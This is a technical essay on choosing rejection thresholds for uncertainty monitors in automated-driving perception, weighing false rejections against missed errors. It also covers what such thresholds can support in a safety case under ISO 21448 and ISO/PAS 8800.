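Few developers can measure the harm of a false rejection in the same units as that of a collision. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) avoids this comparison by limiting one of the two mistakes. Its program discards individual detections, such as a supposed pedestrian, when the detector's uncertainty is above a threshold. The user can allow it to lose, say, 5% of correct detections, and it then finds the threshold that removes the most false ones. Alternatively, the user can require it to remove 95% of false detections while losing as few correct ones as possible.

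With the 5% budget, the method removed about 72% of false detections on the KITTI driving dataset, 38% on the more varied BDD100K and 46% on a collection of unusual scenes. Tightening the budget to 2% roughly halved the number of false detections it removed.

The same 5% budget for lost correct detections had very different effects on the two datasets. KITTI had only about 20 false detections for every 1,000 correct ones, so the program would discard 50 correct detections to remove about 14 false ones. BDD100K had about 310 false detections per 1,000 correct ones, and losing the same 50 correct detections would remove about 118 false ones. A developer who picks 5% for both has in effect accepted losing more than three correct detections for each false one removed on KITTI, and less than half of one on BDD100K, even though the budget doesn't state these ratios.

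Falsely rejecting a correct detection is also hazardous, because the car no longer registers a real object and can collide with it. Keeping a phantom object may only cause needless braking. A threshold that discards many detections may therefore be more dangerous than one that discards fewer, even though it seems more cautious.

### A monitor that rarely intervenes

At the other extreme, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor designed to give reasons that people can read. The monitor learns fuzzy rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to the reliability of an object detector. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss compared it with other monitors on about 2,300 road images, first counting every missed object as harmful and then only those in the area directly ahead of the car.

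| Monitor | Any missed object: safety gain | Any missed object: availability cost | Hazardous misses only: safety gain | Hazardous misses only: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

The neural network's safety gain went from much lower than random rejection's to the highest of all when only hazardous misses counted. Part of the change must come from the monitor itself, because it rejected 8% of images in one test and 77% in the other.

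Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy monitor improves safety without reducing availability. The monitor did reduce availability very little, and more than half of its rejections were correct when every missed object counted as an error. But it caught only about 4% of those errors and none of the hazardous ones. For hazardous errors, the car would have been just as safe, and more available, without a monitor. Only about a dozen images had hazardous errors. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the published totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057, so small differences between monitors mean little.

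### The cases for a lenient and a strict threshold

The argument for a lenient monitor is strongest when the fallback is disruptive. Most batches on an ordinary drive are acceptable, so a strict monitor mainly interrupts a classifier that is working well, and each interruption brings the risks of the fallback. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in simulated trips with no faults, the system entered a fallback an average of 1.5 times per trip at settings with a false rejection rate of 8% or 11%, compared with 0.17 to 0.67 times at settings with a rate of 1% or 2%. (All the averages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trips per setting.) Many missed batches also do no harm, which lowers the average harm from a miss.

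Supporters of a strict threshold can reply that the remaining misses include fatal ones. A simple fallback can prevent these deaths if it comes in time. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of a navigation monitor, re-ran 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which avoided the collision in 82. The study had not yet tested whether braking at other moments would work as well, and its result doesn't include the harm from braking after false alarms.

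Strict rejection also has little effect on overall availability when it happens in conditions that are rare and clearly abnormal. Dario and colleagues make this argument for their image-property monitor, which rejected almost every image with mild noise, including the 68% the network had got right. If one image in a hundred were that noisy, these false rejections would add only 0.007 to the overall availability cost. The monitor's availability cost of 0.150 on uncorrupted images is much harder to defend.

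False rejections are also easier to find and correct than misses. In the example with 10,000 batches, engineers who label the 590 rejected batches will find all 495 false rejections. They would have to label the other 9,410 to find the five misses. A developer who starts with a strict threshold can therefore use data from the road to relax it, while one who starts with a lenient threshold may not learn of a problem until there is an accident.

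Much of the disagreement disappears if the car has more than one fallback, because each can have its own threshold. Suppose that accepting an inaccurate batch carries a loss of 100. Switching to map data carries a loss of 1 if the batch was acceptable and 40 if it was inaccurate, since the map may be out of date. Stopping the car carries a loss of 20 either way. If p is the probability that the batch is inaccurate, the expected losses are 100p for accepting it, 1 + 39p for using the map and 20 for stopping. The car should switch to the map once p exceeds 1.6%, and stop only when p exceeds 49%.

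## What a threshold can support in a safety claim

Before selling a car that relies on a monitored sign recogniser, a manufacturer has to argue that the car is safe enough. Engineers call the written argument and its evidence a safety case or assurance argument. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, by Aravantinos and Schlicht, observes that researchers often cite safety as their reason for estimating a detector's uncertainty but seldom work out how the estimate supports safety engineering.

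For batch rejection, the claim would be that the sign recogniser is acceptably safe because the monitor rejects unreliable batches. The claim depends on four premises:

1. The tolerated error, t, is harmless for the vehicle.
2. The miss rate is below a stated bound.
3. The test data represent the conditions on the road.
4. The fallback is safe and starts in time.

All four have to hold. A very low miss rate is no help if the car reaches the junction before the monitor reacts, or if the batches that count as acceptable contain enough errors to cause a crash.

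### A harmless amount of error

Evidence for the first premise starts with the harm the designers want to prevent. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a person. A simple monitor can check for this danger by comparing the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A laser cannot check whether a speed limit sign was read correctly, so the designers of a sign recogniser have to work out which wrong answers change what the car does, and how many of them it takes to do so.

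A developer who sets t at an arbitrary 0.5 has skipped this work. A low miss rate would not make up for that, because a batch with 25 errors out of 50 would never count as missed.

The developer can reply that the monitor is only one layer of protection. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the car processes 900 batches an hour and 1% of them, or nine, are inaccurate. Suppose also that the car is allowed one severe error every 20,000 hours, the limit that Oboril and colleagues' motorway model implies for matching human drivers. If every missed batch caused a severe error, the monitor could miss only one inaccurate batch in 180,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test the monitor on about 540,000 independent inaccurate batches without a miss.

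If majority voting, map data and other safeguards prevented all but one in 1,000 missed batches from causing a severe error, the monitor could be allowed to miss one in 180 inaccurate batches. About 540 test batches without a miss would then be enough. Counting these safeguards is therefore reasonable, but the safety case must then include evidence for the factor of 1,000. That factor may also be much smaller where it matters most. At roadworks, for example, a temporary sign may be dirty or of an unfamiliar type while the map still shows the old limit, so majority voting and map data can fail together.

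The ranking of monitors can depend on t, which weakens researchers' defence that a provisional t is good enough for comparing them. Farhad and colleagues openly called their 0.5 arbitrary. In fog and frost, the DTS estimator tied for the fewest misses when the tolerated error and the threshold were both 0.5, but had the most when both were 0.4. The tie means little, since only about eight batches were inaccurate at 0.5. Researchers could largely solve this problem by publishing the score and inaccuracy of every batch, so that a developer with a well-founded t could recalculate the results.

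### A bound on the miss rate

An arbitrary rejection threshold τ weakens a safety claim less than an arbitrary t does. Suppose a developer picks a τ of 0.3 because it is a round number, tests it on 299 new and independent inaccurate batches, and finds no misses. The developer can then state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in conditions like those of the test. This bound holds whatever the reason for picking 0.3, though a different threshold might have caused fewer false rejections.

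The second premise has no support without a test that measures the miss rate at the chosen τ. It has weak support if the developer chose τ using the same batches that later supplied the reported miss rate, because the threshold may suit those batches by chance.

The SCUE results are good as research, but they don't provide a useful bound for a safety claim. With a tolerated error of 40%, the best estimator missed 15 of 104 inaccurate batches, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 21%. At nine inaccurate batches an hour, that would be nearly two missed batches an hour.

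A bound on the miss rate is also weak evidence of safety unless we know how many batches are inaccurate. If the miss rate is 1% and nine batches an hour are inaccurate, the monitor misses one about every 11 hours. If fog makes all 900 batches an hour inaccurate, the monitor misses one about every seven minutes at the same miss rate.

Catching some inaccurate batches with an untested monitor is better than catching none if the fallback does little harm, but this supports only the claim that the monitor reduces risk. The stronger claim, that the remaining risk is acceptable, requires quantifying that risk. A monitor with an unknown miss rate can even increase risk if the manufacturer relies on it to justify a weaker classifier.

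### Test data that represent the road

Ferreira and colleagues sort the inputs that can defeat a perception system into several kinds:

- ordinary images that the model gets wrong anyway
- objects outside the classes it knows
- images degraded by weather or a faulty sensor
- familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck
- deliberate attacks, such as painted lines that the model takes for lane markings

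They argue that developers should test a monitor on every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor that detects one threat well may detect another badly. The three SCUE test sets contained fog, frost, snow and blur, which all degrade the image, so they provide no evidence about how well a monitor detects foreign signs or signs altered with stickers.

An engineer cannot tell from a threshold's value in which conditions it worked. If a developer set τ at 0.4 on foggy German roads, an engineer who later uses it in a country with different signs cannot tell from the number that the conditions have changed.

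A deeper difficulty with the third premise is that a monitor for distribution shift is supposed to catch conditions the developers did not foresee, and no test set can contain those. Developers can get partial evidence by calibrating on some kinds of shift and testing on others, as Farhad and colleagues did with blur. If they repeated this with many kinds, they would at least learn how widely the miss rate varies.

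They can also restrict the car to conditions they have tested. This makes the premise much easier to support, but the car then needs a reliable way to detect when it has left those conditions. A rain sensor or the car's location may work better than the uncertainty score, since neither depends on the classifier.

### A fallback that works in time

According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors for machine learning examine whether the monitor raises a warning, but not what the system does next. They also cite evidence that tests on recorded data give overly optimistic results, because some safety violations appeared only when researchers ran the whole system in simulation. Evidence for the fourth premise therefore has to come from tests of the complete vehicle. The relevant time runs from the first misread sign until the fallback takes effect, including the time the batch takes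 to fill.

The best fallback depends on the cause of the failure. Software that removes haze may help in fog, but it cannot help a classifier that has no class for the sign in front of it. For unknown objects, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any fallback that relies on getting a better answer. The cause cannot be determined from a batch score, so the developer needs a fallback that is safe for every likely cause.

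The threshold determines how often the car uses the fallback, so false rejections can become a safety problem. Suppose the monitor makes 45 false rejections an hour, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a severe injury. False rejections alone would then cause a severe injury about every 22,000 hours, more than four times as often as human drivers on German motorways have a collision with severe or fatal injuries. A safety case that reports only the miss rate would omit this risk.

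A developer can choose a mild fallback, such as ignoring the sign recogniser for a few seconds and keeping to the last known speed limit. This avoids sudden braking and is probably harmless on a long stretch of road with one limit, but it may not be harmless where the limit has just dropped from 50 to 30 km/h outside a school.

### A binary signal in a Bayesian network

The threshold may still matter when the monitor's output is combined with other evidence. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, a 2025 study from the University of Hull, tried such a combination in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at a set distance.

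The researchers combined the evidence in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values, given the values of the variables that influence it. The inputs were the recognised speed limit, the vehicle's speed, the distances between vehicles, sensor accuracy and a signal from SafeML. The output was a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the vehicle switches to a fallback such as a reduced form of adaptive cruise control.

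In this study, the researchers applied SafeML to single images rather than batches. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare each image's red, green and blue pixel values separately with those of training images from the predicted class, and calculated a p-value for each channel by resampling. They then applied a cut-off of 0.01 to reduce the three p-values to a binary signal, reliable or unreliable.

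The paper gives contradictory rules for this last step. Under the published formula, an image is unreliable if any one channel has a p-value of 0.01 or less. The next sentence requires all three channels to deviate, and also has the inequality the wrong way round. The sentence after that returns to one channel being enough. The choice of rule greatly affects how many familiar images the monitor would flag:

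| Rule | If the channels are independent | If the channels always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Any one channel is enough | 3.0% | 1% |
| All three channels must deviate | 0.0001% | 1% |

A dark photograph is usually dark in all three colour channels, so the channels are far from independent. Under the published formula, the monitor should therefore flag between 1% and 3% of familiar images. A sign in the original GTSRB recordings stayed in view for 55 images on average, so the monitor would wrongly flag between 0.5 and 1.6 images per familiar sign.

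Even these figures depend on the resampling being suitable, and the paper does not describe it in enough detail to check. If the researchers drew individual pixels at random from all the training images of a class, each resample would mix light and dark signs and closely match the class as a whole. A single real photograph has its own brightness and would nearly always differ more from the class than the resamples do. The monitor would then flag almost every image, including those the classifier had read correctly.

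### What the platooning study measured

P-values for correctly classified images could settle this question, but the researchers reported p-values for only two images, both misclassified. The classifier had labeled a 70 km/h sign as 60 and an 80 km/h sign as 120. The p-values for both images were zero to four decimal places in every channel, so SafeML flagged both under either rule. One of the images was very dark and partly hidden.

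The researchers then ran the network on ten scenarios with the SafeML signal and six without it. The distances and sensor settings stayed the same throughout. The results follow only four patterns:

| SafeML signal | Speed compared with the recognised limit | Probability of "fully safe" | Probability of "critical ML failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, or no SafeML | At or below | 42.5% | 4.1% |
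| Reliable, or no SafeML | Above | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Unreliable | At or below | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| Unreliable | Above | 3.0% | 42.5% |

Without SafeML, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most probable state. One scenario in the paper lists a speed limit of 30 km/h and a speed of 80 km/h, yet the network gave "fully safe" a probability of 42.5%. This illustrates why a system should represent the possibility that its classifier is wrong.

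With SafeML, "critical ML failure" was the most probable state in all eight scenarios with an unreliable signal, whatever the vehicle's speed. The binary signal alone therefore determined whether the vehicle used its fallback in the reported cases. The 0.01 cut-off mattered just as much with the Bayesian network as without it. A p-value of 0.009 would have had the same effect as zero, while 0.011 would have had no effect.

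Two of the eight flagged images were false alarms, because the classifier had read the sign correctly. The researchers describe the fallback in these cases as non-disruptive, but they did not measure its effect on the platoon. They also call one of the two unflagged images misclassified, although their table gives the same class for the prediction and the truth. The ten scenarios therefore include at least one missed error if the text is right, but none if the table is right.

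The ten scenarios cannot provide a false rejection rate or a miss rate, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. The paper does not report how many signs the classifier misread, how many of those SafeML flagged, or how many correctly read signs SafeML flagged. The scenarios can show only that the mechanism works as designed, which is not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that SafeML "significantly improves" the detection of high-risk scenarios. The researchers leave real-time performance and real hardware to future work, so the study provides no evidence that the fallback would start in time.

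The missing rates matter for the network itself. Suppose the classifier misreads 1% of images, and SafeML flags 90% of those and 3% of the correctly read images. About 23% of flagged images are then misread. If SafeML instead flags 30% of the correctly read images, the share falls to about 3%. A network should respond very differently in these two cases, but the paper gives no measurements to support the probabilities it uses.

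### Separate estimates for each driving situation

These rates would also differ between a clear day and a foggy night. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of driving conditions, such as fog at dawn. They intend the evidence to come from vehicles in service, for example in shadow mode, where a component runs in real traffic without influencing the car.

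For a component with r successes and s failures in a situation, the method gives

estimated success rate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The extra terms represent a starting assumption of 50% that carries the same weight as two observations. If the situation is uncertain, the method splits the observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

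In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles, though the simulated car always had correct information about its situation. Herd and colleagues then tested the method on an object detector, using labelled images from the BDD100K driving dataset in place of field data. The table shows their results for detecting people.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
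|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65.3% does not show how poor the result in fog was. That result is imprecise because it covers only 22 people, but the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%, so the drop is probably real. The interval assumes independent detections, though several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the car out of such conditions or collecting more data. Oddly, they class this as a situation where performance appears adequate but uncertain, although the detector missed about three out of four people.

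It also missed a third of the people on clear days. Missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian counts the same as missing one directly in front of the car, though Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some misses are more dangerous than others. The first premise remains unsettled because even a detection rate for each situation doesn't show which misses are dangerous.

A few misclassified observations can also distort the estimates for rare situations. Suppose the car sometimes confuses fog with clear weather, and 1% of the clear-day observations are counted as fog. These roughly 42 observations would raise the estimated success rate in fog from 25% to about 51% and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate would be much too high and also more certain, although Herd and colleagues conclude that such mix-ups mainly make the situations look more alike and do not lead to overconfidence.

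The method also cannot cover situations that nobody defined, and it gives old evidence the same weight as new. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 combinations.

A developer could apply the same approach to a batch monitor by counting caught and missed inaccurate batches in each situation. This would support the third premise much better than a single miss rate, but it needs far more data. If the 104 inaccurate batches in the stricter SCUE test had been split evenly across eight situations, each would have had only 13. Even if the monitor missed none of those 13, its true miss rate in that situation could be as high as 21%.

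### Standards and regulation

Carmakers use several published standards to structure such arguments. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken, for example because a function cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. It covers both driver assistance and full automation, and its introduction names machine learning as an area where these hazards are relevant.

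ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends that standard to AI components, including both AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so it concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineering of the whole vehicle, so a developer has to get the evidence that t is harmless from that work.

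Both standards have clauses on the subjects of the four premises:

| Premise | Clause in ISO 21448 | Clause in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tolerated error | 6.5, acceptance criteria for the residual risk | 9.5.5, metrics, measurements and threshold design |
| Bounded miss rate | 12.3, methods and criteria for evaluating safety | 8.6, quantitative targets and qualitative arguments |
| Representative test data | 11.3, residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios | 11.4.8, dataset validation |
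| Safe and timely fallback | 8.3.4, handing over authority | 14.6.2, technical safety measures during operation |

According to the introduction to ISO 21448, developers have to include map data in their evaluation if the maps can affect safety, so falling back on the map does not complete the safety argument. The introduction also warns that a driver who wrongly thinks a function is active can be in danger as a direct result. A car that stops using its sign recogniser without telling the driver could cause this mistake.

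The standards still apply after the car is on sale. ISO 21448 has a clause on activities during operation, such as monitoring incidents in the field. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, which would include the threshold if the argument depends on one.

Germany's DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives requirements and recommendations for estimating uncertainty in machine learning. It includes runtime monitoring among the applications, has sections on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, and uses traffic-sign recognition as an example. But its scope expressly excludes the uncertainty criteria needed for safety functions and for assistance systems. The Hull researchers mention that the document cites SafeML. Given the exclusion, this citation cannot count as approval of any threshold for use in a car.

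The European regulation on intelligent speed assistance sets accuracy figures, but its tests exclude fog, heavy rain and snow, so passing them provides no evidence about a monitor meant for bad weather.

ISO lists its 2022 standard as due for revision, and the next edition was still a working draft in July 2026. ISO also plans to revise the 2024 document and has registered a vocabulary part for a planned ISO 8800 series. It began a further project, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, in June 2026. DIN lists DIN SPEC 92005 as current and has since published a separate specification on runtime monitoring, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), which deals with performance losses not caused by an attacker.

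### What to disclose

A safety claim that rests on a rejection threshold should state:

- the tolerated error t, whether it counts images, signs or distance, and the hazard analysis behind it
- the rejection threshold τ, how the developers chose it, and whether they tested it on separate data
- the numbers of inaccurate and acceptable batches in the test, the misses and false rejections among them, and the confidence limits
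- how far the test batches overlapped or showed the same signs, and how the developers counted batches exactly at the limit
- the results for each driving condition, and the conditions they did not test
- the share of batches they expect to be inaccurate in service
- the fallback, the time from the first error until it takes effect, and the harm it can do after a false rejection
- the other safeguards the claim relies on, and the conditions that could defeat them together with the monitor
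- the changes to the car, the classifier or the roads that would require a new test
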